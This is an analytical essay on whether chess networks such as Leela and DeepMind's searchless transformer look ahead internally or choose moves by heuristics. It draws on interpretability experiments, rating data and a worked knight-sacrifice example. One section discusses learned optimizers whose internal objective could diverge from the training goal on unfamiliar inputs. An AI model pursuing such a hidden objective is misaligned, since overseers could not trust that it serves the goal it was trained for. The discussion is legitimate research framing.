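If the three-ply circuit can recognize checkmate, it plays Ng6+ in A. In B it finds that Rh4+ isn't mate and that White would be seven points behind, so it rejects the sacrifice. A five-ply version that counts material would wrongly sacrifice in B because its search stops mid-exchange. Both versions search, so an error in a position like B is weak evidence against search, just as a correct move is weak evidence for it.

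A smothered mate is a checkmate by a knight against a king that its own pieces have boxed in. In one version that experienced players know by sight, Black has a king on h8, pawns on g7 and h7, and a rook on f8, and White has a knight on h6. White moves the queen to g8, next to the king. The knight protects the queen, so the king can't take it and the rook has to. The knight then gives mate from f7.

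A network could recognize it the same way and give the queen move a high score whenever this arrangement appears. It would also need to detect whether a black piece guards f7, so its internal state might contain information about a square that matters only on the third ply. Disturbing that information might well change the network's move, even though the network would not have calculated the rook's capture or evaluated the final position.

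Finally, some networks, such as Leela's and that of Ruoss and colleagues, are trained on the results of search. We can't tell from this training how they choose a move, because a lookup table, a collection of patterns and a minimax circuit could all reproduce the same search results on the training positions. According to Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system searches depends on the algorithm inside it, not on its inputs and outputs.

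### The argument between Jenner and p.b.

The smothered-mate case is close to the objection that p.b. raised in the comments on Jenner's post. For p.b., look-ahead is a general procedure that combines two simpler skills, predicting moves and evaluating the positions they lead to. A multi-move pattern is specialized knowledge, and the network has to use examples to learn its exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 or a black knight on g2 that guards h4.

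p.b. claimed that Jenner's methods could not, even in principle, distinguish a network that relies on the pattern from one that looks ahead. Both would have to represent whether the rook could use h4, so removing the information stored on that square would damage the choice of move in either. According to p.b., the two differ in how the information got there. Of the six criteria, a pattern can meet representation, return and effect without meeting derivation.

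Lin and colleagues found a feature in Leela that marks squares from which an enemy rook or queen could give check. The piece must be able to reach the square within two moves, with at most two other pieces in the way. A handwritten rule for such squares held in 98.3% of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 39.5% of the cases that fit the rule. The feature concerns possible future moves, but a program could compute it from the current board without playing out any line.

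Jenner replied that patterns and look-ahead lie on a continuous spectrum. A network could learn the g6 sacrifice for exactly these squares. It could learn a slightly more general version that also covers the mirror image, where the king is on a8 and White controls b8. Or it could learn that the h7 pawn is effectively pinned and so doesn't protect g6, an idea that would also apply when another white piece captures on g6. Generalizing further in this way eventually leads to a very general algorithm. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, and thought some of the paper's evidence pointed to mechanisms that Leela uses across a broad range of positions.

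p.b. described a spectrum between pattern recognition based on memorization and pattern recognition based on general components. A network surely has components that compute whether a bishop on d2 can reach h6. But if no training position had shown a piece blocking the rook's check, nothing would connect the bishop's move to the failure of the sacrifice Ng6+, and the network would go wrong. A network that looked ahead would go through the moves, find the block and reject the sacrifice. For p.b., the test is therefore whether the network can handle combinations it has never encountered.

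Jenner answered that generalization also comes in degrees. Suppose the training data include a bishop blocking a rook's mate on h4. The network might learn nothing about the same block when the rook is on h3, or it might generalize to the whole h-file, to rook mates anywhere, to mates by bishops, or even to a rook that traps a queen. At the most general extreme, Jenner imagined a player who uses simple tree search without complex heuristics, and whose results depend only on how much calculation a position requires. Jenner did not expect to find such a player in practice, and noted that humans don't play this way either.

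P.b. responded that the argument didn't need a sharp boundary, only a part of the spectrum that is clearly pattern recognition and would still produce the paper's results. P.b. and Jenner also disagreed about what would happen if researchers withheld a tactical motif from part of the training. P.b. expected the network to fail, while Jenner thought it might succeed if the motif was narrow.

By then they had noticed that they were arguing about different things. To p.b., it didn't matter how broadly a pattern applies. Looking ahead means examining a future position, which can give near certainty about a mate that nobody has seen before. This matters most for deep combinations, because there are so many possible ones that almost every one is new. In a blitz game, p.b. would make the sacrifice on g6 instantly after checking a few conditions, whereas calculation takes deliberate effort to imagine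 one move after another.

P.b. and Jenner were closer to agreement in a later discussion. P.b. argued that the spectrum from pattern recognition to search must have a turning point, because pattern recognition improves by storing more knowledge and search needs less of it, but doubted that Leela had reached that point. Jenner also expected most of Leela's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. But Jenner saw no particular turning point on a scale from a lookup table to brute-force search without heuristics, because a system needs to store less as soon as it moves away from the table.

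Positions A and B show how much depends on what a network saw in training. If it saw many blocked mates, both accounts predict that it will play Ng6+ in A and avoid it in B. If it saw the mate many times, but never a block by a queen whose path the knight had just opened, P.b. would expect a pattern-based network to play Ng6+ in both positions and a network that looks ahead to avoid it in B. Jenner would allow for cases in between, such as a network that had learned about bishops dropping back to h6 and generalized this to a queen on h5.

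P.b. is right that showing that h4 matters to the network doesn't show how the network worked that out. Generalization is more informative on this point, but a network may succeed on a new combination because its patterns consist of very general parts, and it may fail even though it looks ahead. On p.b.'s own definition, look-ahead depends on move prediction, and a network that has never seen the block may not predict it, much as Leela's full search can miss a move to which the policy head gives a very low probability. This explanation for failure is weaker in B, where the block is Black's only legal move and any process that closely follows the rules would have to find it.

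Derivation therefore seems best treated as a matter of degree, measured by the range of unfamiliar positions a single mechanism can handle. This accepts Jenner's continuum and keeps p.b.'s test for placing a network on it.

### Search with an explicit objective

Hubinger and colleagues are interested in a narrower kind of search. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap does something useful by keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for a way to do so.

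A conventional chess program fits this definition well. Its objective is in one part of the program, which scores final positions, and a programmer can replace it. If checkmating the opponent counted as −1 instead of +1, the same search would avoid the mate on h4 in position A. The six criteria don't require a replaceable objective in one place. A network could evaluate future positions with thousands of chess-specific features spread across its layers and have no single component that represents winning.

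Hubinger and colleagues care about this distinction because training doesn't directly specify a learned optimizer's objective, which could match the training goal on familiar inputs but differ from it elsewhere. Leela's policy head shows how indirect the link between training and objective can be, since it learned to reproduce a search's choices rather than to win games as such.

Jenner doubts that Leela has a search of this kind. According to Jenner's post, any search Leela has learned would be specific to chess and probably involve many heuristics, and it could work without any representation of the goal of winning. Redirecting a search to a new goal would require something like a slot that holds the current goal, and Jenner thought it quite unlikely that Leela has one. The team didn't specifically look for such a slot, so this is an expectation rather than an experimental result.

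An accurate value head doesn't show that a network chooses its moves by an explicit objective, because the policy head doesn't use the value head's estimate.

One commenter suggested that an explicit objective might not matter for safety if researchers could identify the future actions that justify an AI system's present ones. Jenner agreed that an explicit objective might be less crucial than the post implied, but cautioned that the Leela results would not show, for example, whether Leela is really "trying" to win or pursuing another objective that usually coincides with winning. A network whose only objective was to drive enemy pawns away from the king would also play Ng6+ in position A.

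## Grandmaster strength without explicit search, and what it implies

Because strong chess networks play so well, many people suspect that they look ahead. As far as anyone knows, everything else that plays at that level looks ahead, so it seems reasonable to expect the same of a network. Whether this is a good argument depends partly on how strong the networks are and how they choose their moves.

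### How DeepMind's network chooses a move

The best-known searchless network is the one that Ruoss and colleagues trained at DeepMind to imitate Stockfish's evaluations. Stockfish gives an evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, which the researchers converted to a win percentage using a standard Lichess formula:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An even position has a win percentage of 50%, and a one-pawn advantage has 59%. A forced mate counts as 100%, however many moves it takes. The researchers divided the 0–100% range into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the correct bin.

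They also tried two other training targets, and each of the three leads to a different way of choosing a move:

| Training target | Network's input | Network's prediction | Move the program plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | position and a candidate move | win percentage after the move | the legal move with the highest prediction |
| State value | position | win percentage for the side to move | the legal move that leads to the worst position for the opponent |
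| Behavioral cloning | position | Stockfish's best move | the legal move with the highest probability |

The main network, with 270 million parameters, predicts action values, but some later papers describe it differently. Miłosz and colleagues call it a one-ply lookup over the positions after each legal move, which fits the state-value version better. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) describes it at one point as predicting a move directly from the board, which is what behavioral cloning does.

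The distinction matters because the state-value program makes each move on the board before it runs the network, whereas the action-value network never receives the resulting position. For Ng6+ in position A, the action-value network's input is the board with the knight still on e5 and the move from e5 to g6. The network has to account for the effect of the move as well as anything that follows.

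In a test with smaller networks trained on a million games, the action-value version was 492 Elo points stronger than behavioral cloning, and the state-value version was 257 points stronger. But the action-value network had about 30 times as much training data, because each position has an action value for every legal move. When all three networks had 40 million examples, the action-value and state-value versions were about equally strong, at 252 and 264 points above behavioral cloning. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that behavioral cloning does worse because its labels give only the best move, without rating the others.

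### Strength with and without search

The researchers compared their network with AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish in a tournament and on 10,000 Lichess puzzles. In the "value head" rows, the program compares the values of the positions reached by each legal move.

| Player | Explicit search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 270M network | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy head | no | 1777 | 56.1% |
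| AlphaZero, value head | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy head | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value head | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

DeepMind's network was far stronger than AlphaZero playing without search, although AlphaZero's network is only about a tenth of the size. DeepMind's network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, but was 171 Elo points weaker in games. It was also 412 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that produced its training labels.

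A search of 400 simulations added 478 points to AlphaZero's value head and 440 to Leela's. If these networks look ahead internally, that lookahead evidently cannot replace even a fairly small explicit search.

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that memorization can't explain the network's strength, which seems right. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, along with 14.7% of the positions from ordinary games, mostly from the opening. But this excludes only something like a lookup table, because a network that had learned general patterns would also play well in new positions.

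They also tested whether the number of layers matters. A transformer might carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers, in which case extra layers could allow it to look further ahead. The researchers trained networks of different depths, adjusting the width of the layers to keep the total number of parameters the same:

| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 54.7% | 40.5% | 79.5% | 81.3% | 79.5% |

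The large improvement from 4 to 8 layers is what we would expect if the network needs to perform several steps in sequence, but both look-ahead and recognizing a complicated pattern can require this. To recognize a pattern, a network might first work out which pieces attack which squares, then which defenders are pinned, and then whether a sacrifice tends to work. The lack of improvement beyond 16 layers is equally ambiguous, because the deepest network also had the narrowest layers. It is unclear why four layers did worse than two. These were small networks trained on a tenth of the games, so the experiment provides little evidence for or against look-ahead.

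### Searchless play in 2026

The strongest results for searchless networks now come from the Leela project. In Monroe and colleagues' tournament, their 191-million-parameter network, Leela-CF, reached ratings of 2374 with its policy head and 2466 with its value head, each with a margin of error of nearly 40 points. Further training by Miłosz and colleagues raised the policy head's rating by at most about 17 points.

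The 2374 is the more interesting figure because the policy head chooses a move with about 1/56 of the computation that DeepMind's network needs, and the program doesn't try out any moves. Playing this well therefore doesn't require comparing candidate moves one at a time.

The Leela networks, like DeepMind's, learned from search results. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a transformer of similar size without them, using 1.07 billion games between humans rated at least 1800. Its rating was 1837, or 1890 after further training on games by stronger players. These ratings come from games against a weakened Stockfish and aren't on the same scale as Leela's, but Badanin describes the model as far weaker than the systems that learned from engines.

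General language models are weaker still when they answer without written reasoning. The best such model on chessbenchllm's leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, is gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, from 2023, with a rating of 1643, although the leaderboard includes models released as recently as November 2026. GPT-5.5 with thinking switched off is rated 103, while a program that plays random legal moves is rated 400. A model can be rated below random play because it forfeits the game if it makes an illegal move and then another on its retry.

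Written reasoning usually improves a language model's chess rating a lot. GPT-5.2 is rated 645 without reasoning and 1072 with reasoning set to high. The top language model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has reached 2243 with reasoning, though over only 13 games. A model that reasons in writing runs a forward pass for every token and can write out future moves, so its rating is weak evidence of what one pass can do.

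The rating of the strongest language model for chess doesn't measure the strength of a single forward pass either. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to a Leela network and trained it to explain its choices. They estimate its rating at 2697, but the model writes an explanation and a principal variation along with its move.

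### Is this grandmaster strength?

The grandmaster title, awarded by the International Chess Federation (FIDE), normally requires a FIDE rating of at least 2500 and several very good tournament results, mostly at slow time controls. When Ruoss and colleagues first published their work in February 2024 as "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search", they based "grandmaster-level" on the network's blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess.

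That rating is high even for a grandmaster. Bhaskar and colleagues give the median grandmaster's Lichess blitz rating as 2730. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Lichess automatically pairs human players with others of similar strength, while bots play only the humans who choose to challenge them. Many of the network's opponents may therefore have been much weaker than a grandmaster's usual opponents.

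A rating earned against weaker players can depend on very few games. If the network's opponents had an average rating of 2300, the Elo formula would put the network at about 2810 for a score of 95% and about 2900 for a score of 97%. The network played 174 games against humans, so those scores differ by only three or four games. Lichess uses a more complicated formula and the figure of 2300 is invented, but the real rating is likely to be sensitive in the same way.

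Goldberg (2024) made a different objection, that the network's training prevents it from playing like a grandmaster in positions that are already won. With two rooks against a bare king, almost every move keeps the win percentage at 100%, so the network can't distinguish the moves that make progress and may move the rooks aimlessly. Ruoss and colleagues describe a milder example from a real game, in which one of their smaller networks could have forced mate in three but played a mate in five. The network also can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw, because its input doesn't include earlier positions.

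DeepMind's program has a workaround for each problem. If a move would cause a third repetition, the program sets that move's win percentage to 50%. If the network's five best moves all score above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agrees, the program plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. Goldberg points out that the program therefore uses search.

This is a fair criticism of the claim that the player on Lichess was searchless. It matters less for the question of how the network finds good moves, because Stockfish only helps once the game is overwhelmingly won, and so wouldn't help in position A, where Ng6+ is the only winning move. But some of the overwhelmingly won games might have ended in draws without Stockfish, so the 2895 rating probably overstates the strength of the network alone.

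In *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), the Leela Chess Zero project questioned whether DeepMind's network was the best of its kind. The project tested several of its own networks on 1,000 difficult Lichess puzzles and compared the results with the accuracy figures in DeepMind's paper. The newest Leela networks solved more puzzles than DeepMind's when both chose moves by value. BT4, the best of them, solved more than DeepMind's even when it chose moves with its policy head.

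The puzzle samples were not identical, and success on puzzles doesn't guarantee strength in whole games. But DeepMind's own tournament later also favored Leela's networks, and the revised paper acknowledges that they are stronger than DeepMind's when neither uses search.

Lin and colleagues also call BT4 "grandmaster-level" and report that its policy head won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. Five games are too few to distinguish a master from a grandmaster. If we ignore draws, a player rated 2300 would win five in a row against a 2100-rated opponent about 25% of the time, and a player rated 2500 would do so about 62% of the time, only two and a half times as often.

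Miłosz and colleagues noted in August 2026 that this was the only reported record for these networks against humans outside Lichess blitz, which is one reason they prefer the term "master". Games at classical time controls are still missing. They would be a harder test because a human opponent can use the extra time to calculate, but the network can't.

"Master" is the safer word for these reasons, though "grandmaster" is defensible if it refers only to blitz games against humans on Lichess. The choice makes little difference to the argument about look-ahead, which people could also make about master level because Belle needed search to reach it.

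### Why Leela's Lichess ratings disagree

Published ratings for Leela's policy head are also inconsistent. Jenner and colleagues cite LazyBot, a Lichess bot that uses only a Leela policy head and has had blitz and rapid ratings above 2600. They studied a slightly larger network, which they think is probably somewhat stronger. When Sandmann and colleagues put that larger network on Lichess, its ratings ranged from 2099 to 2306.

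Part of the difference could come from the openings. To avoid repeating the same games, Sandmann and colleagues had their bot choose its first five moves at random, in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. If the chance of a serious mistake were 5% on each of these moves, the bot would make at least one in about 23% of its games. In the researchers' own tournament, choosing at random for the whole game, instead of always playing the first choice, lowered the network's rating from 2268 to 1367.

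But this can't be the whole explanation. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a Leela policy head on Lichess with almost no randomness in the opening. It reached a rating of only 2224 in 37 games, almost all of them against other bots.

The Lichess ratings probably disagree mainly because the bots faced different opponents. DeepMind's network was rated almost 600 points higher against humans than against bots. A gap even close to that would explain the disagreement if LazyBot mostly played humans and the bot of Sandmann and colleagues mostly played other bots. The tournament results, which don't depend on who is playing on Lichess, are much closer, at 2292 for the policy head that Ruoss and colleagues tested and 2268 for the one that Sandmann and colleagues tested.

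### The argument from strength

We can now state the argument more carefully:

1. Every known method of playing chess at this strength looks ahead.
2. This network plays chess at this strength.
3. Therefore, this network looks ahead.

The statement about known methods is true if it means methods whose workings we understand. Conventional engines look ahead because their programmers wrote a search, and strong human players also calculate. But nobody fully understands how the searchless networks choose their moves, so the statement doesn't cover them.

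To conclude from a network's strength that it looks ahead, we would need to know that every possible method of playing that well involves looking ahead, including methods we haven't discovered. We can't establish that without finding out whether these networks are exceptions, so assuming it makes the argument circular.

Endgame tablebases show that strong play doesn't require look-ahead in principle. Nobody could build a tablebase for the whole game, because chess has roughly 10^44 possible positions, so the link between strength and look-ahead depends on practical limits.

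The methods we understand all use search because a programmer can write a basic search in a few pages of code, whereas nobody can write out the enormous number of patterns and exceptions that strong play without search might require. We would therefore expect hand-written programs to search even if a pattern-based method could work. Training a large network on billions of examples is a new way to obtain such a method, and the record of older programs is little evidence of whether it succeeds.

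The known methods are not independent of one another, so counting each new engine as further confirmation would exaggerate the evidence. Deep Blue and Stockfish use versions of the same search, and Leela began as a copy of AlphaZero.

Even before examining a particular network, there are reasons to take seriously the possibility that it has learned to look ahead. Earlier attempts to play by pattern recognition produced weak programs, and looking further ahead has improved almost every program that researchers have tested. If a network could learn even a little look-ahead, it would probably predict Stockfish's evaluations better, so training would tend to reinforce it.

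The conclusion is also vaguer than it seems, because "looking ahead" can mean different things. Stockfish compares a huge number of lines, while a network might follow a single line for three plies, and only in certain tactical positions. A rating summarizes results over many games, so we can't use it to determine which of these the network does, or whether look-ahead played any part in a particular move.

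### A worked example of the update

We can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much a network's strength should change our minds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that before seeing any results we think there is a 30% chance that a network of this kind will learn to look ahead in at least some positions, and that 30% of networks that look ahead would become as strong as DeepMind's, compared with 10% of those that don't.

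The probability that a network both looks ahead and becomes this strong is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The probability that it becomes this strong without looking ahead is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Once we learn that the network is this strong, the probability that it looks ahead is

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.07) ≈ 0.56

So the network's strength raises the probability from 30% to 56%. The result depends heavily on how likely we think it is that a network could become this strong without look-ahead:

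| Chance of this strength without look-ahead | Probability of look-ahead after seeing the strength |
|---|---|
| 25% | 34% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 0.3% | 98% |

Someone who believes that patterns can hardly ever produce master-level chess will be almost certain, given the network's rating, that it looks ahead, while someone who thinks patterns could do it fairly easily will barely change their mind. Both are reasoning correctly from their own assumptions, but the rating can't settle their disagreement because what patterns can achieve is the question in dispute.

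We can also easily count the same evidence twice. The record of older programs might lead us to raise our initial probability of look-ahead, or to think that a network without look-ahead is less likely to be strong. If the record fully accounts for one adjustment, we shouldn't use it again for the other. Similarly, the ratings of 2895 and 2299 describe the same network, so the second adds little to the case for look-ahead once we have used the first.

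### Search during training and search at move time

One might also argue that these networks must have absorbed some of the search because they learned from its results. Goldberg emphasizes how much search went into the training, estimating that Stockfish can examine about 250,000 positions in the 50 milliseconds it spent on each move.

Very little of that work reaches the network. In position A, Stockfish would find that Ng6+ forces mate, so the move's training label would be the highest of the 128 bins. In position B, suppose Stockfish evaluated the position after Ng6+ at −5 pawns for White. The formula converts this to a win percentage of about 14%, which falls in the 18th bin. Each label contains only the bin, so it leaves out moves such as White's rook going to h4.

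Training would reward a network that calculated the block on h5 just as much as one that had learned to rate the sacrifice lower whenever a black queen is on the fifth rank.

Ruoss and colleagues say that their network has learned a good approximation of Stockfish's search-based algorithm, and that we should view large transformers as able to approximate algorithms in general rather than as "mere" pattern recognizers. Their results support the first claim if it means that the network's evaluations are often close to Stockfish's. The results don't show that the network reaches those evaluations by similar steps, because the experiments compare only outputs.

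One of their smaller experiments varied the amount of search behind the labels. They trained 9-million-parameter networks on evaluations for which Stockfish had spent between 0.05 and 0.5 seconds per move:

| Stockfish's time per move | 0.05 s | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles the network solved | 84.0% | 85.4% | 84.3% | 83.3% |

Training on labels from ten times as much Stockfish search did not consistently improve the networks. They were apparently limited by what they could learn from the labels rather than by how deeply Stockfish had searched. This would make sense if the networks relied on patterns, but also if they looked ahead only a short way and so could not use what deeper search added to the labels.

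Badanin's model learned from human games without any engine evaluations, but it could still have learned to look ahead. The players had often calculated several moves ahead, and a network might predict their moves better if it learned to do some of the same calculation.

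## What an explanation by heuristics alone would have to supply

The claim that a searchless network uses only heuristics isn't yet testable, because we can explain any success or failure on a puzzle by supposing that the network had or lacked a suitable heuristic. Yet people often treat this claim as the default explanation, to be accepted unless somebody proves look-ahead.

A testable version would have to supply:

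1. a list of features that a program could read from the present board without playing any moves
2. a rule for combining the features into a score for each legal move
3. an estimate of how many features this takes, and whether they fit in the network
4. a prediction of which positions the network will get wrong

### The conditions for the knight sacrifice

In position A, Ng6+ forces mate because seven conditions hold. Position B meets six of them.

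| Condition | What it depends on | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The knight can reach g6 and give check | knight on e5, king on h8 | yes | yes |
| The king has no escape | pawn on g7; bishop covers g8 through d5, e6 and f7 | yes | yes |
| Only the h7 pawn can take the knight | no other black piece attacks g6 | yes | yes |
| The rook can reach h4 | e4, f4 and g4 are empty | yes | yes |
| The h-file is clear | h5 and h6 are empty, and h7 will be | yes | yes |
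| Black can't capture on h4 | black pieces that can reach h4 | yes | yes |
| Black can't block the check | black pieces that can reach h5, h6 or h7 | yes | no |

Combining the conditions is easy. A neuron that adds one point for each condition and fires only above 6.5 points would fire in A and not in B. The last condition is difficult to detect because the black queen's path to h5 isn't open yet.

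Moving only the black queen and leaving every other piece in place tests how far a simple feature would get. The queen could go on any of 51 empty squares, and from seven of them it would check White's king. Hand analysis of the other 44 shows that the mate works with the queen on 14 squares and fails on 30.

A rule that uses only the queen's current moves could reject the sacrifice if the queen can move to g6, h4, h5, h6 or h7, or if it blocks the bishop or the rook. This rule is right for 38 of the 44 squares. It wrongly accepts the sacrifice with the queen on a5, b5 or c5, where the path to h5 opens only when the knight leaves, and on g8, where the queen can block on h7 once the pawn has gone. It wrongly rejects the sacrifice with the queen on g6 or h4, where White captures it on the way to mate.

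Ignoring White's pieces when working out where the queen can go corrects a5, b5 and c5 but introduces errors on a4 and b4. Under the new rule, the queen could capture the rook on h4 from either square, but the bishop on c4 still blocks the fourth rank. To get all five squares right, the rule has to specify that the knight and the rook leave their squares and the bishop stays, so it describes much of the board as it will stand three plies later.

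These errors provide the predictions that a heuristic explanation needs. A network that relied on the queen's current moves would tend to play Ng6+ with the queen on a5 or c5, where it fails. A network that ignored White's pieces would tend to miss the mate with the queen on a4 or b4. A network that worked out the line correctly would get all four positions right. The position with the queen on b5 is a poor test because White can take the queen with the bishop.

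### How the list grows

Each further ply changes the board that the later conditions apply to. By the time the rook reaches h4, the squares e5, h7 and d4 have become empty and a black pawn has arrived on g6. The rook's departure from d4 makes no difference in position A. But if the bishop stood on a2, where it would still cover g8, a black queen on b4 could pass through d4 and capture the rook on h4.

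The list of conditions grows faster when Black has a choice of replies. In a mate in two with one legal reply, the pattern has to cover only one final position. If Black had three replies at each turn, a mate in three would have 9 final positions and a mate in four would have 27. With seven conditions per position, that makes 63 and 189 conditions, though many would overlap.

Lines that don't end in mate pose a further problem. In position B, for example, the pattern must indicate whether the ending after the exchanges on h5 is good for White. That depends on pieces anywhere on the board, including the rook on a8, which played no part in the combination.

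A network could store such cases separately or build them from shared parts. The knight can come to g6 from five squares, and the bishop can cover g8 from six. The rook can come from 21 squares on the third, fourth and fifth ranks, and the queen can stand on about 44. That makes roughly 27,720 arrangements of the four pieces, even if nothing else on the board changes. Testing each piece separately would take only 5 + 6 + 21 + 44 = 76 tests. The actual number of tests is somewhat higher, because the test for the queen depends on which square the knight leaves.

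The largest model in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) has 243 million parameters and 15 layers. The sub-networks that update each square have 4,096 neurons per layer, or 61,440 in total. If the network devoted one neuron to each arrangement, this one mating motif would take up 45% of them. The comparison is rough because networks can spread a feature across several neurons, but a plausible heuristic account has to use shared parts.

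The most useful part would be a test of whether a given piece can reach a given square. Jenner and colleagues found attention heads in Leela that follow the moves of particular pieces, and these could contribute to such a test. A network that looked ahead would need the same test, so finding it would favor neither heuristics nor search.

### Arithmetic by heuristics

The most complete heuristic explanation of a network so far concerns arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models could have learned something like the column method taught in school, or memorized the answers.

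To find the parts of the network that matter, the researchers first replaced one component's output with its output on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama3-8B, this identified a few attention heads, which bring the numbers and the operator together, and the sub-networks that then produce the answer. When the researchers substituted average values everywhere else, these components still accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough.

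Most of these neurons respond to simple numerical patterns. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. If another neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would have their scores raised by both. Each neuron has only a small effect, but enough of them together can single out the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation into types they had defined beforehand. They then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the prompts to which the type applied, and by less on other prompts. Their study therefore supplies a list of types, a rule for combining them, a count, and a prediction about which prompts should lose accuracy when a type is switched off.

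Its account of the model's natural errors is weaker. The researchers expected to find fewer relevant neurons for the prompts the model got wrong. They found more, but these neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

To test whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier algorithm, the team examined another model, Pythia-6.9B, at several stages of training. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced its accuracy almost to zero at every stage, so the model seems to have relied mostly on heuristics from early on.

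This result may not carry over to chess for two reasons. The researchers chose the categories and counted a neuron as a match if it overlapped enough with one of them, so the neurons may have a more systematic organization that the categories miss. The models also read each number up to a limit as a single token, which hides the digits that the column method uses. A model that read digits separately might have learned a different method.

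### Othello and the problem of exceptions

Othello-GPT, a closer analogue to chess, is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, trained on sequences of random legal moves in the board game Othello to predict which moves are legal next. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's pieces. A conventional program would replay the game to reconstruct the board, then check the lines from each empty square.

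Researchers who analyzed the network in 2024 concluded that it probably uses a "bag of heuristics" instead. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 toward the opponent's color. The rule doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, and when it is wrong, as it sometimes is, later layers correct the record.

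The network appears to predict legal moves by recognizing whole lines of pieces. Neurons in three layers almost perfectly matched 75.2% of the 1,036 line patterns that make a move legal. Removing such a neuron from the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average, as one would expect if many neurons contribute. The researchers could not rule out a compact algorithm operating alongside these rules. A follow-up project, *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model*, describes the board reconstruction with more regular rules, each covering a direction and a number of pieces to flip.

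That regularity matters because a long list of rules can also be an algorithm laid out in parallel. A program can check every square by running one line-checking routine repeatedly. A transformer has to check all the squares within a few layers, so it may need a separate copy of the routine for each. One commenter on the Othello work doubted that a more algorithmic solution would be any simpler in such a network.

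Legal moves in Othello also suit heuristics particularly well. The complete list of patterns has only 1,036 entries, and matching one of them is enough to make a move legal, whatever else is on the board. A knight sacrifice, by contrast, can be ruined by any one of many exceptions. The Othello and arithmetic results show that networks can do precise work with large collections of rules, but neither task required a network to detect when a distant piece makes an otherwise perfect pattern fail.

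### Do residual networks consist of shallow paths?

Jenner and colleagues mention a more general reason to expect heuristics, which concerns how these networks are built. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, so information can pass through the block or go around it. For an input x and three blocks f₁, f₂ and f₃:

after block 1: y₁ = x + f₁(x)

after block 2: y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁)

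after block 3: y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

A residual network with n blocks has 2ⁿ routes from input to output. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) argued in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* that such a network acts like many shallower networks whose results it adds together. If Leela worked this way, it might choose moves by combining many simple judgments, without a long chain of reasoning.

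Their evidence came from image classifiers. Removing one block from a trained residual network with 54 blocks and 110 layers usually hardly changed its accuracy, while removing a layer from a conventional 15-layer network reduced its accuracy to chance. As they removed or swapped more blocks in the residual network, errors increased gradually. Most of the training signal traveled along paths only 10 to 34 layers long.

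*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports that a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error rate of 6.42% on a standard image test, close to that of 110-layer networks with the same number of parameters.

The short paths that Veit and colleagues identified are 10 to 34 layers long, and Leela has only 15 layers. A procedure with ten successive steps would therefore count as shallow by their standard, but it could still be long enough to follow a mate in two. The paths also aren't independent, because f₂ operates on the sum of x and f₁(x) and its output can depend on the combination.

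Average accuracy may also hide what the long paths do. A chess network with a layer removed could still choose sensible moves in most positions but fail in exactly those that require a long calculation.

Leela's layers do not improve its play evenly. Sandmann and colleagues fed the intermediate state after each layer to the policy head and had the resulting players compete. The rating was 1,117 after 12 of the 15 layers and 2,268 after all of them, so the last three layers added more than 1,100 points. This doesn't look like independent votes accumulating steadily. However, the policy head was trained on the final layer's output, so the earlier layers may contain useful information in a form it can't use.

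### How much search would fit in one forward pass?

The opposing account has to fit in the network too. Monroe and Chalmers put the cost of one forward pass of their largest model at 12.8 billion operations. Suppose the network spent all of them on an exhaustive search, with 35 legal moves in every position:

| Plies | Final positions | Operations per final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 366 million |
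| 2 | 1,225 | 10.4 million |
| 3 | 42,875 | 299,000 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 8,530 |
| 5 | 52,521,875 | 244 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 7 |

By this measure, a three-ply search fits easily, and a five-ply search leaves enough operations per position for a material count. Monroe and Chalmers use 20 as their rough number of legal moves, which would leave 200 operations per position even at six plies. But these figures are generous, since they assume the network does nothing but search and wastes no operations.

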